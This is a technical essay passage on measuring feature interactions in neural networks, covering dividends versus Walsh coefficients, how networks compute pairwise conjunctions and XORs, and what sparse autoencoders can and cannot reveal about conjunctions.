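All three indices spread the three-way dividend of −6 over smaller sets. They give chemistry and explosives a negative pairwise score, although those two features interact only when the user claims to be a teacher. This may be acceptable in a summary of what influenced an output, but it hides the information needed to find a three-way conjunction. Ma and colleagues also note that Shapley's weighting makes the features' presence correlated across the sampled subsets. Walsh products are then no longer orthogonal, and variance can no longer be split by order.

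### Why dividends amplify noise

Suppose each response has an independent measurement error with standard deviation σ. A k-way dividend adds and subtracts 2ᵏ responses, so its error has standard deviation σ√(2ᵏ), which is about 2.8σ for three features and 32σ for ten. A Walsh coefficient at p = 0.5 averages all 2ⁿ responses with plus or minus signs, so its error has standard deviation σ/√(2ⁿ) at every order, or about 0.35σ with three features in total.

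The response with no features present is added or subtracted in every dividend. If the measurement of that response is off by 1, all eight dividends in the example are off by 1, but each Walsh coefficient is off by only 1/8.

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, found the same pattern in simulated protein data, where the features are amino acids at particular positions. Effects computed relative to one reference protein had larger errors than the individual measurements, and these errors grew sharply with the order of the interaction. Effects averaged over many proteins had smaller errors than the measurements. In work on language models, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 algorithm for finding large dividends fails in practice because of amplified noise, even though one version was meant to tolerate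 noise. *SPEX* uses Fourier coefficients instead.

Averaging does not help at the highest order, however, because a set that contains all the features has only one background. In the potassium channel data, the mean errors of the dividends at orders one to four were 0.26, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.81. Averaging over backgrounds reduced the first three to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 but left the fourth at 0.81. Dividing by 16 to get a Walsh coefficient shrinks the four-way term and its error by the same factor. A Fourier analysis therefore keeps noise from spreading through the other terms, but it does not make a highest-order interaction easier to distinguish from zero.

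The choice between dividends and Fourier coefficients also doesn't change what a fitted model predicts, as long as both versions include all terms up to the same order. When Ma and colleagues fitted their models both ways, the predictions agreed to within two trillionths. This point is central to a dispute about proteins. Park and colleagues reanalysed 20 datasets and found that separate effects and pairwise interactions, combined with an S-shaped output curve, explained a median of 96% of the variance. They argued that earlier studies had overestimated high-order interactions by measuring all effects relative to one reference protein.

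Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, replied that many of those studies had used least-squares fits exactly equivalent to the new method, and that only the interpretation of the coefficients differs. The two positions are partly compatible. Dividends computed directly from individual measurements do accumulate noise, but rewriting a least-squares fit in another form cannot remove an interaction from it.

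### The conjunction of three rare features

The variance at each order depends heavily on how common the features are. Suppose features A, B and C are each independently present with probability p, and a unit is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The unit is 1 with probability p³, so its variance is p³(1 − p³).

Adding A to a background changes the unit only if B and C are both present, so the average effect of A is p². The average contrast for a pair is p, the probability that the third feature is present. The three-way difference is always 1. Putting these averages into the formula for c(S)² gives the variance at each order:

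- order one: 3 × p(1 − p) × p⁴
- order two: 3 × p²(1 − p)² × p²
- order three: p³(1 − p)³

Dividing by the total variance gives the shares below. The last column is the best pairwise model's output, 1 − (1 − p)³, when all three features are present and the correct answer is 1.

| p | Order one | Order two | Order three | Pairwise model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 0.875 |
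| 0.1 | 3% | 24% | 73% | 0.271 |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 3% | 97% | 0.030 |

If each feature is present half the time, a pairwise model looks adequate because it explains 86% of the variance and is never off by more than 0.125. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the best pairwise model explains only 3% of the variance and barely responds to the conjunction. The same unit has the same dividends in both cases, 1 for the full set of features and 0 for every smaller set.

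The share of variance at order k is the probability that exactly k of the three features are absent, given that at least one is. When the features are rare, all three are usually absent, so most of the variance is at order three. The same rule works for conjunctions of other sizes. For two features, the pairwise term accounts for 33% of the variance at p = 0.5 and 98% at p = 0.01. For ten features at p = 0.5, about five are typically absent, so a pairwise model explains only about 5% of the variance. Pairwise models therefore look adequate only for conjunctions of a few common features.

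Most SAE latents are rarely active. If 100 of 32,000 latents are active on each token, as in some of the Qwen Team's dictionaries, the average latent is active on about 0.3% of tokens. For three independent latents active at that rate, about 99% of their conjunction's variance would be at order three. That share can be much lower in experiments that switch latents on and off. Ma and colleagues mainly keep each selected latent with probability 0.5, so a pure three-way conjunction would have only 14% of its variance at order three. At 0.75, which they also tried, it would have under 3%. Their pairwise models may therefore predict such experiments well even if pairs would not be enough on natural text.

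A high share of variance explained can also mislead if the response has other causes. Suppose feature A adds 1 to the response on its own, and the conjunction of A, B and C adds another 1. At p = 0.01, a pairwise model explains about 99.99% of the total variance, because all three features occur together in only one in a million inputs. It still misses nearly all of the extra response on those inputs. An auditor concerned about a rare trigger should therefore look at the size of the finite difference as well as its share of the variance.

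These figures assume that the features are independent, but real features often aren't. If C is present in nearly every text that has both A and B, a pairwise model may be almost as accurate as one with a three-way term. The products for different sets would then also be correlated and, as Fumagalli and colleagues explain, the variance would no longer divide into a separate part for each order.

### Parity

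Three-way parity is 1 if an odd number of the three features is present and 0 otherwise. Adding A changes it from 0 to 1 if an even number of the other features is present, and from 1 to 0 if that number is odd. At p = 0.5 these cases are equally common, so the average effect of A is zero. Parity is the earlier product of three variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the pairwise contrasts also cancel, though they are now +2 and −2. The three-way difference is 4, and the third-order term accounts for all of the variance, which is (1/4)³ × 4² = 0.25. Park and colleagues simulated protein data with only third-order effects and, as expected, their models limited to individual and pairwise effects explained none of the variance.

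Parity is an extreme case because the Walsh products at p = 0.5 are themselves parity functions, as *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains. Three-way parity therefore needs only one Walsh coefficient besides the constant, but its dividends are 1 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three.

A search that discards pairs whose average contrast is zero would miss this function, even though every pair interacts when the third feature is held fixed.

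With rare features, parity behaves in the opposite way to a conjunction. At p = 0.01, about 96% of parity's variance is at order one, because two features are seldom present together and parity usually indicates only whether one of them is present. The rarity of the features is therefore not enough to predict which orders will matter.

### What counts as absent

All of these measures depend on how the researcher removes a feature. For model inputs, Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three methods: setting the input to a fixed baseline value, drawing a value from its overall distribution, and drawing a value from its distribution conditional on the inputs that remain. Drawing from the overall distribution can create combinations that never occur in real data. Drawing from the conditional distribution avoids this, but it can make a purely additive function appear to have interactions.

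For example, suppose A and B are always equal, each is present half the time, and the response is A + B. The expected response is 1 when neither feature is known. If A is known to be present, B must be too, so the expected response is 2. It is also 2 if B or both features are known to be present. The contrast is therefore 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. This interaction comes from the correlation between A and B, since the function only adds them. If the researcher instead draws the unknown feature from its overall distribution, the expected response with one feature known to be present is 1.5, and the contrast is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

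Dividends also depend on the reference state. Measured from an input with no features, a three-way conjunction has a single non-zero dividend. If an auditor instead starts from an input with all three features, removing any one of them changes the response by −1. Removing more has no further effect, so the two-way differences are +1 and the three-way difference is −1. Swapping the two states changes only the signs of Walsh coefficients, so the variance at each order stays the same. Walsh coefficients do depend on how frequent the features are, and *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) stresses that the same function has different coefficients under a different input distribution.

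There is no standard baseline value. Li and Zhang used the average value for tabular data and some images, zero for images of handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. Ren and colleagues call choosing an optimal baseline an open problem. They adjust the baselines within a small range around the average so that fewer dividends are large. This shortens the explanation, but the resulting baseline does not necessarily represent absence well.

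For internal features, the main choice of baseline is between zero and the feature's average. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(A + B + C − 2) outputs 1 when all three features are present at strength 1 and 0 when any is missing. With a baseline of zero, the three-way dividend is 1 and each pair's dividend is 0. If each feature is present half the time and the baseline is its average, 0.5, the unit outputs 0.5 when two features are present and the third is "absent". Each pair's dividend is then 0.5, and the three-way dividend is 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so changing the baseline reverses the sign of the three-way interaction. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the average is 0.01 and the three-way dividend is 0.97, so the choice makes little difference to this unit when its features are rare.

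## How networks compute and store conjunctions

A single neuron can compute the conjunction of two features. If each feature is either 0 or 1, ReLU(A + B − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. But the neuron also outputs 1 if A is present at strength 2 and B is absent.

Many recent language models use SwiGLU neurons, which avoid this problem. Each neuron takes two linear readings of the activation vector, applies a smoothed version of ReLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other. If one reading picks up A and the other picks up B, the product is zero whenever either feature is absent, however strong the other feature is. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons of this type in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

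A network can easily compute any one conjunction. Computing one for every pair of features is harder, because 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons at one neuron per pair.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

Hänni and colleagues proved that one layer of ReLU neurons can make every pairwise conjunction linearly readable with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided that few features are present at once. In this task, which they call Universal AND, the inputs are m features, each present or absent, with at most s present at a time. A linear readout of the layer must give the AND of every pair, 1 or 0, with an error below ε.

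The construction connects each neuron to each feature at random, with a small probability p. Every connection has a weight of 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron is therefore active whenever at least two of its features are present, so its activation alone doesn't show which ones. But every pair of features has its own set of neurons that connect to both, and the readout for the pair is the average activation of that set.

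For example, take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.05. Each neuron connects to about 50 features and so responds to any of about 1,225 pairs. Each pair has about 25 neurons in common. If three features are present, the average readout for the pair A and B is close to the correct value:

| Features present | Average readout | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and one other | 1.05 | 1 |
| A and two others | 0.10 | 0 |
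| Three others | 0.007 | 0 |

In the second row, each of the 25 neurons receives one input from A, which the offset cancels. Each of the two other features has a 0.05 probability of reaching a given neuron and adding 1 to its activation, so the average activation is 0.10. Without sparsity, this interference would obscure the signal. If A were present with 29 other features, the readout would average 1.45, higher than the value meant to indicate both A and B.

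Individual pairs vary around these averages, and with half a million pairs some will have much larger errors. To control the worst case, Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√d, where d is the number of neurons. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons. The largest error, which arises when one feature of the pair is present, is roughly proportional to s²(log m)²/√d. For a fixed s, they use the looser bound (log m)⁴/√d, so a layer needs (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, up to a constant factor. The number of pairs grows much faster, in proportion to m².

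The theorem describes what happens when m is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, dividing by ε² gives 2.5 trillion neurons, five times the number of pairs. The theorem leaves out a constant, so this isn't an estimate for a real network, but the theorem doesn't show that sharing neurons reduces the number needed for a million features. The small example needs far fewer neurons because it controls only the average error.

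In a real model, the features reaching a layer already overlap in superposition. Hänni and colleagues handle this by building an approximate readout of each feature into the layer's input weights, which raises the required width to about √m/ε², ignoring logarithms. Errors accumulate if later layers compute further conjunctions from the results, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. Such a deep network needs a width of about m^(2/3) for a fixed s, although Shi and colleagues note that the argument is only a sketch.

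The construction also extends to larger sets. For three features, the offset becomes −2, so a neuron is active only if at least three of its features are present. But keeping 25 neurons for every triple in the example requires raising p from 0.05 to about 0.14. This makes higher-order conjunctions noisier when they share neurons, because if two of the three features are present, each unrelated feature adds about 0.14 to the false reading.

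These results count neurons but not the readout weights, which differ for every pair. Shi and colleagues describe related work by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that counts the parameters needed to specify a task. A layer needs a width of only about log n to store n sparse features. But a network of fixed depth and numerical precision that can be set up to compute any chosen list of n conjunctions needs a width of at least about √(n log n). Ignoring constants, that is about 4,500 dimensions to compute a million conjunctions, compared with 20 to store a million features.

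### Random layers compute conjunctions too

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights, rather than designed ones, makes all pairwise conjunctions readable, again for sparse inputs. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and the neurons have no bias.

The readout for A and B adds the activations of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, and subtracts those of the rest. If only A is present, a neuron's activation depends only on its weight for A, so the two groups have the same average activation and cancel. If both features are present, the two weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second. In units of the weights' standard deviation, the average activation is about 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a readout of 1. The remaining error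 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

An untrained layer can thus make a conjunction readable, even if no later layer uses the conjunction. Hänni and colleagues suggest that some of the features SAEs find may also go unused.

### What training finds

*Compressed Computation* tested what a network learns when it is trained on Universal AND. In the main version, the network had 100 input features, exactly three of them present at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. Because two particular features are rarely present together, the training loss gave equal total weight to the "both", "one only" and "neither" cases.

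The trained network did not use the sparse construction. Every neuron contributed to every output, and each neuron's input weights took one of two values. In a representative case, about three-quarters of the weights were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of features, the neurons then fall into four groups. With an offset of 0.05 and no other features present, their activations are:

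| Features present | 0.1 for both | 0.1 for A, −0.25 for B | −0.25 for A, 0.1 for B | −0.25 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 for "both" and 0 for the other rows. Different weights on the same columns give any other function of the two features. For XOR, the readout adds 20/3 times each middle column and subtracts 40/3 times the last column. Other active features add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

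The sparse construction reads each pair from a few neurons with little interference, while the trained network used all its neurons, with more interference in each. *Compressed Computation* calculates that the error variance is approximately proportional to s²/d for the dense network and s/(√d(log m)²) for the sparse one, so the dense network has less error when s is small compared with √d/(log m)². Training also penalized large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons.

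This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two designs at such a small size. With natural logarithms, the formula for p gives 0.67 for 100 features and 1,000 neurons, so even the "sparse" construction would connect each neuron to about two-thirds of the inputs. The more striking result is that the trained network stayed dense even when it had enough neurons to give every pair its own. When ten or more features were present at once, training tended towards worse solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions was approximately 0.4 × (A + B), which contains no conjunction.

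The training loss also affects what a network learns. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) used a simpler task, in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features separately. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features accurately and dropped the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Shi and colleagues report that each feature then used five to seven neurons, which is closer to the sparse construction than to the dense network. The task involves no conjunctions, but the result shows that training can also produce sparse sharing.

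### XORs in a language model

In 2024, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, ran experiments to test whether LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta language model, represents XORs of arbitrary features. Marks expected that it would not, because separate directions for features A and B are not enough to make their XOR readable.

The data were 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country, some true and some false, and 1,500 negations of such statements. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each statement had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks took the layer 14 activation vector at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%.

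The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect on the test statements. A probe that detects "Alice OR not" would get only 75% on "Alice XOR not", because it is wrong when both are present. Accuracy on the training statements would have been weak evidence, because the activation vectors have 5,120 entries and a linear probe can usually separate 2,400 training examples under any labels.

Marks then split the statements into negated and non-negated groups and subtracted each group's average vector from the vectors in that group. This prevents a linear probe from detecting "not", but a probe could still detect "Alice XOR not". The result also held for generated texts followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed".

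Some of these XORs are less arbitrary than others. A statement with "not" is true when the city isn't in the named country, so "not XOR true" indicates whether the city is in that country, which is useful for a model to compute. "Alice XOR not" and "true XOR banana" have no such obvious meaning, so they are better evidence that models compute arbitrary XORs.

As a control, Marks shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves some of the weights' statistics. "Alice" and "not" were still readable, but the probe for their XOR was at most 75% accurate. This suggests that the XOR signal depends on training.

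The control does not necessarily contradict the theorem about random layers, because the theorem assumes sparse inputs and constructs each readout from known weights. A probe trained on 2,400 noisy examples may fail to find the same readout. One person who replied to Marks passed random vectors through ten untrained ReLU layers and found that XORs became readable only if each input contained many copies of the same features. Real models often represent information redundantly, but it is unclear whether they do so enough to make XORs readable.

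### Problems with the experiments

Other replies pointed out that some probes had scored well below 50%, which shouldn't happen if the training and test examples are independent. Marks agreed that the split had made them dependent. Suppose the data contain 20 statements about India, half of them true. If nine of the true ones and seven of the false ones go into the training set, a probe may learn that statements about India are usually true. The test set then has one true statement about India and three false ones, so a probe that labels them all true gets 25% right.

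This problem lowers test accuracy, so it probably does not explain the nearly perfect accuracy of the XOR probes. But it makes the shuffled control harder to trust, because that control's low score was the evidence that XORs depend on training. Marks later repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated texts, partly to check that scores far below 50% disappeared in a larger dataset.

A partial failure to replicate casts more doubt on the general claim. Another researcher put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of 100,000 Amazon reviews and tested a different model. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment each exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, no better than an "or" probe. The researcher called this an early result. According to another reply, XOR probe accuracy in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at a particular point in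 training. The evidence therefore suggests that XORs are readable for some pairs of features in some models, but probably not for arbitrary pairs.

### Useful computation or by-product

The model may compute the XORs because it is useful to compute many combinations in the early layers, before there is enough context to tell which ones matter. It may also compute other, meaningful combinations that happen to correlate with "Alice and not", in which case a probe can add up their signals.

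The rival explanation is that the XORs are a by-product of the network computing each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, each have a fixed total amount of attention to divide, so a head that brings in information about both A and B may bring in less about A when B is present. Neurons that contribute to both features can cause similar distortions.

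Even a small distortion can make XOR readable, whether or not the model has any use for it. In the earlier example of an interaction contrast along a new direction, the average vectors were (0, 0, 0) for neither feature, (2, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (2, 1, 0.5) for both. With coordinates x, y and z, the score ½x + y − 4z gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is XOR. If the distortion is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same readout needs a weight of −40 on z, which works only if there is very little noise along z.

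Such by-products should be weaker than the features that cause them. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth or seventh. This fits the by-product explanation, but a model that computed XORs as features in their own right might also store the less useful ones weakly.

The strength of XOR signals affects how well ordinary probes generalize. Suppose a probe learns to detect truth only from statements that begin with "Alice". On those statements, "true XOR Alice" is the opposite of "true". If the two signals are equally strong, the probe relies on both equally, so they cancel on "Bob" statements and the probe performs at chance. Marks found that probes transferred well between the names, but less well from ordinary statements to negated ones.

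In *Compressed Computation*, reading out an XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading out one feature. Standard probe training penalizes large weights, so probes tend to use the single feature. This may explain why probes usually generalize even when XORs are readable.

If a model separately stored the XOR of every possible set of features, N features would require about 2ᴺ XORs, which is impossible for any large N. Marks tested only pairs. Higher-order XORs are less likely whether XORs arise from interference or are learned because they are useful, since interference should weaken as more features are involved and combinations of many features are seldom useful.

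None of these experiments shows that LLaMA-2-13B uses "Alice XOR not". A conjunction may be incidental even if its measured interaction contrast is clearly non-zero, and only a causal test can show whether later layers rely on it. An incidental conjunction could still matter after fine-tuning, which might connect it to the model's behaviour more easily than it could build one from scratch.

### Dedicated neurons or many shared ones

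In the sparse example, a neuron responds to 1,225 mostly unrelated pairs, and in the dense network every neuron contributes to every pair. If language models relied mainly on shared designs like these, most of their neurons would look like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, which is evidence that the computations that activate neurons strongly don't rely mainly on shared designs.

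Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example of a feature spread over unrelated neurons. In an image model, a car feature appeared to feed into a group of dog neurons, and researchers thought later neurons recovered the car from the group. Cammarata, who helped find the example, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

According to Cammarata, neurons that respond to several things often acquired those responses in related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This neuron behaves more like an OR of related triggers than a conjunction.

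A neuron can also have the same effect on the output for several different combinations. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the output when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

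This suggests a middle possibility, in which several understandable neurons each compute part of a conjunction. Google DeepMind's experiments with athletes' names are consistent with this, since the neurons that themselves computed the non-additive effect typically supplied less than half of it.

Shared conjunctions could most easily remain in weak activations. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons that the model had selected for each token, and the loss, which measures prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some have mixed roles.

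inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, so a conjunction in a large model has more places to be.

A small rise in average loss is also weak evidence that rare conjunctions were preserved. If a combination matters on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5, the average rises by 0.0005. For a model with an average loss of 2, that is a 0.025% increase, less than a hundredth of the 2.9% that these studies allow. Zeroing weak activations could therefore remove many rare conjunctions with little effect on average loss. Cammarata's estimate has a related limitation, because the share of neurons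 with one function depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored.

When a rare conjunction has its own neuron, text that strongly activates that neuron can help an auditor recognize the conjunction. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write such text, and some of it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. If a conjunction is spread across many weakly activated neurons, the auditor needs a method that combines their activations, such as an SAE.

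## What standard sparse autoencoders show and miss

An SAE can combine many weak neuron activations into one latent, so it may reveal a conjunction that no single neuron shows. But a standard SAE adds up the separate contributions of individual latents, and information about pairs comes only from comparisons that researchers make after training. Describing SAEs as tools for finding pairwise interactions, as people sometimes do when contrasting them with newer methods for higher orders, is therefore wrong.

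### An additive decoder

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an additive decoder, so removing an active latent subtracts the same vector from the reconstruction whichever other latents are active. The interaction contrast for any pair of latents is therefore zero, and the decoder is a first-order model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) rely on this additivity in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* when they move latents from one SAE into another and add up the contributions from both.

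The encoder has thresholds, so a single latent can still respond to a combination of features A and B, for example by computing ReLU(A + B − 1). But the SAE does not connect this latent to the latents for A and B, so a researcher has to work out from examples what it responds to.

Some encoders also make latents compete. Under the TopK rule, a latent can drop out because others have higher scores. This interaction between latents comes from the limit on how many can be active, not from anything the network computes. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder more thoroughly. The new encoder picks the latent that best fits the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. The decoder still adds up the latents' contributions. On an artificial tree of concepts, this method preserved the tree's structure better than standard SAEs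 did.

### Comparing latents

Researchers usually compare latents by how often they are active together or by the angle between their decoder directions.

| What the researcher examines | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | Which inputs activate it, including combinations | Which other latents represent the parts |
| Co-occurrence of two latents | Whether they are active together more often than chance predicts | Whether anything in the network responds to the pair |
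| Angle between two directions | Whether the latents add overlapping patterns to the activation vector | Whether they are ever active together |

Raw counts of co-occurrence are highest for common latents. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, corrects for this with the phi coefficient, which compares the probability P that both latents are active with the value expected by chance:

φ = (P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B)))

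The coefficient φ is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that are always active together. In the earlier example of passages in French and passages that mention Paris, φ is about 0.38.

Co-occurrence can also miss a real conjunction. Suppose A and B are independent, each is active on 1% of tokens, and a latent C is active exactly when both are. Then φ between A and B is 0, so a search for high values would miss the pair. The φ between C and either feature is about 0.10, well above the average absolute value of about 0.002 that Levinson measured in an SAE for GPT-2 large. But φ between C and A would be just as high if C were a rare kind of A, as a poodle is a kind of dog.

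Pairwise counts also do not determine how often three latents are active together. If each pair is active together on 1% of tokens, all three could be active together on 1% of tokens or on none.

In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke found clusters of latents in GPT-2 Small that tend to be active together and jointly describe one property, such as a token's position in a web address. Some of these latents acted compositionally, while others helped resolve an ambiguity in the text. Latents can have a high co-occurrence score in either case. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups latents of a text-embedding model into families by linking those with a co-occurrence score above 0.1. The cutoff keeps the number of links manageable but can easily exclude rare combinations.

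Cosine similarity is the usual measure of the angle between two directions. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *C²R* (2026) and *Tree SAE* (2026) measure "feature composition" by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent. A high average suggests that several latents carry the same information.

Suppose features A and B have directions u and v at right angles. A latent along u + v has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so comparing directions would reveal the compound. But if the network stores "A and B" along a third direction, at right angles to both, a latent for that direction has a similarity of 0 with u and v. Comparing directions therefore finds compounds that are only sums and misses the non-additive signals that are better evidence of a conjunction.

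### Why one latent is cheaper than two

SAEs often learn latents for combinations of features anyway, because one combined latent can have a lower sparsity penalty than two separate ones. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, and both are present at strength 1, so the activation vector is u + v. An SAE can reconstruct this vector perfectly with two latents, one along each direction, or with one latent along u + v. The two latents each have an activation of 1, so the older L1 penalty, which adds up activations, is 2. The single latent, with its direction rescaled to length 1, has an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41.

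The rescaling matters because SAEs trained with this penalty keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

If the penalty counts active latents instead, it falls from 2 to 1. For a combination of k features at right angles, using one latent reduces the L1 penalty from k to √k and the count from k to 1, so the reduction grows with k.

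Leask and colleagues illustrate the result with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to reconstruct a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, needs only one. If there is room for nine latents, the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even if colour and shape are independent and the network has no signal for "blue square". Finding a "blue square" latent is therefore weak evidence that the network computes the conjunction.

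When a dictionary has too few latents to represent every feature and pair, which ones it learns depends partly on how often they occur. Under the earlier loss, with a penalty of 0.05 per active latent, a latent for a pair lowers the loss by 0.05 whenever the pair occurs. A latent for a feature missing from the dictionary removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.05, so it lowers the loss by 0.95 whenever that feature occurs. If one latent is available, training should favour the pair only if it occurs more than 19 times as often as the missing feature.

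Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove a more general result for a simplified model in which every feature has strength 1 and the feature directions are at right angles. If every latent stands for a single feature, the average squared error plus the average number of active latents equals the average number of features present. For example, if four features are present and three latents are active on average, the average error is 1. Latents that merge features can make this sum smaller, and the optimal amount of merging depends on how often features occur together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, in experiments on artificial data, training clearly recovered the features only while their co-occurrence stayed below a critical level.

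### A toy model and an objection

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for this effect in data built from four known features, grouped into two pairs. Every input contained one feature from each pair, like a colour and a shape, with strengths drawn independently between 0 and 1. A small network stored the features in a plane, with the members of each pair at opposite ends of an axis.

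SAEs trained on this network's activations almost always found four diagonal directions instead, each halfway between a feature of one pair and a feature of the other. Changing the learning rate and the strength of the penalty did not reliably fix this, nor did adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between latents. The diagonal directions are the original ones rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles among them are the same, and comparing angles within the dictionary cannot distinguish the two solutions.

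Readers objected that the data might not single out the "true" features. The SAE receives only points in a plane, and diagonal axes describe those points as well as the original axes do. In the first version of the experiment, the two features in an input always had equal strength, so every point lay on a diagonal. Anders agreed that the features in that version were not the intended ones.

The objection also applies when the strengths are independent. The points then fill a square evenly. The average L1 penalty for reconstructing a point is 1 with the original axes and about 0.94 with the diagonals. Nearly every point needs two active latents in both cases, so a penalty on the number of active latents would be about the same for either set of axes. The SAEs found axes with a slightly lower L1 penalty, which is not quite the same as giving each combination its own latent.

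In a further test, 75% of inputs contained only one feature. If the network stores the features in the same arrangement, the original axes now have a lower average penalty than the alternative, about 0.63 against 0.77. The SAEs found the original features more often, but not consistently. Since the penalty favours the original axes here, it cannot explain the remaining failures. Training probably settled on poor solutions, which may be a particular problem in such a small model. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features when there are many possible combinations and each is rare.

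### Taking latents apart

Researchers can check whether an SAE's latents look like sums of simpler ones, even without knowing the language model's true features. Leask and colleagues first compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. When they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, which suggests that the smaller SAE had missed information. Others made it worse by repeating information the smaller SAE already captured. Some of these redundant latents closely resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

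They then trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German topics, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

To test these decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on the network. These results are good evidence that many latents share recognizable components.

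The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence about conjunctions, partly because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be noise, further components or the combination-specific signal that a search for conjunctions needs to find. Decomposing a latent's direction also does not show when the latent is active. "German", "famous" and "scientist" fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, so those three features alone cannot explain a latent that is active only for Einstein.

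Levinson trained the two SAEs together, penalizing the main SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average absolute φ by 7.5% and increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. The new SAE had separate latents for "too" meaning "excessively" and "too" meaning "also", which an ordinary SAE had merged. A stronger penalty increased co-occurrence instead.

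The average interpretability score, which measures how well a language model recognizes examples of a latent from its description, rose from 0.230 to 0.248. This is limited evidence, because Mencattini and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores track the mixing of concepts less well than much simpler measures do. The penalty also discourages any latent whose direction resembles a sum of shared components, whether or not the network uses the combination. Levinson accepts that an "Einstein" latent may belong in the dictionary.

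### Absorption

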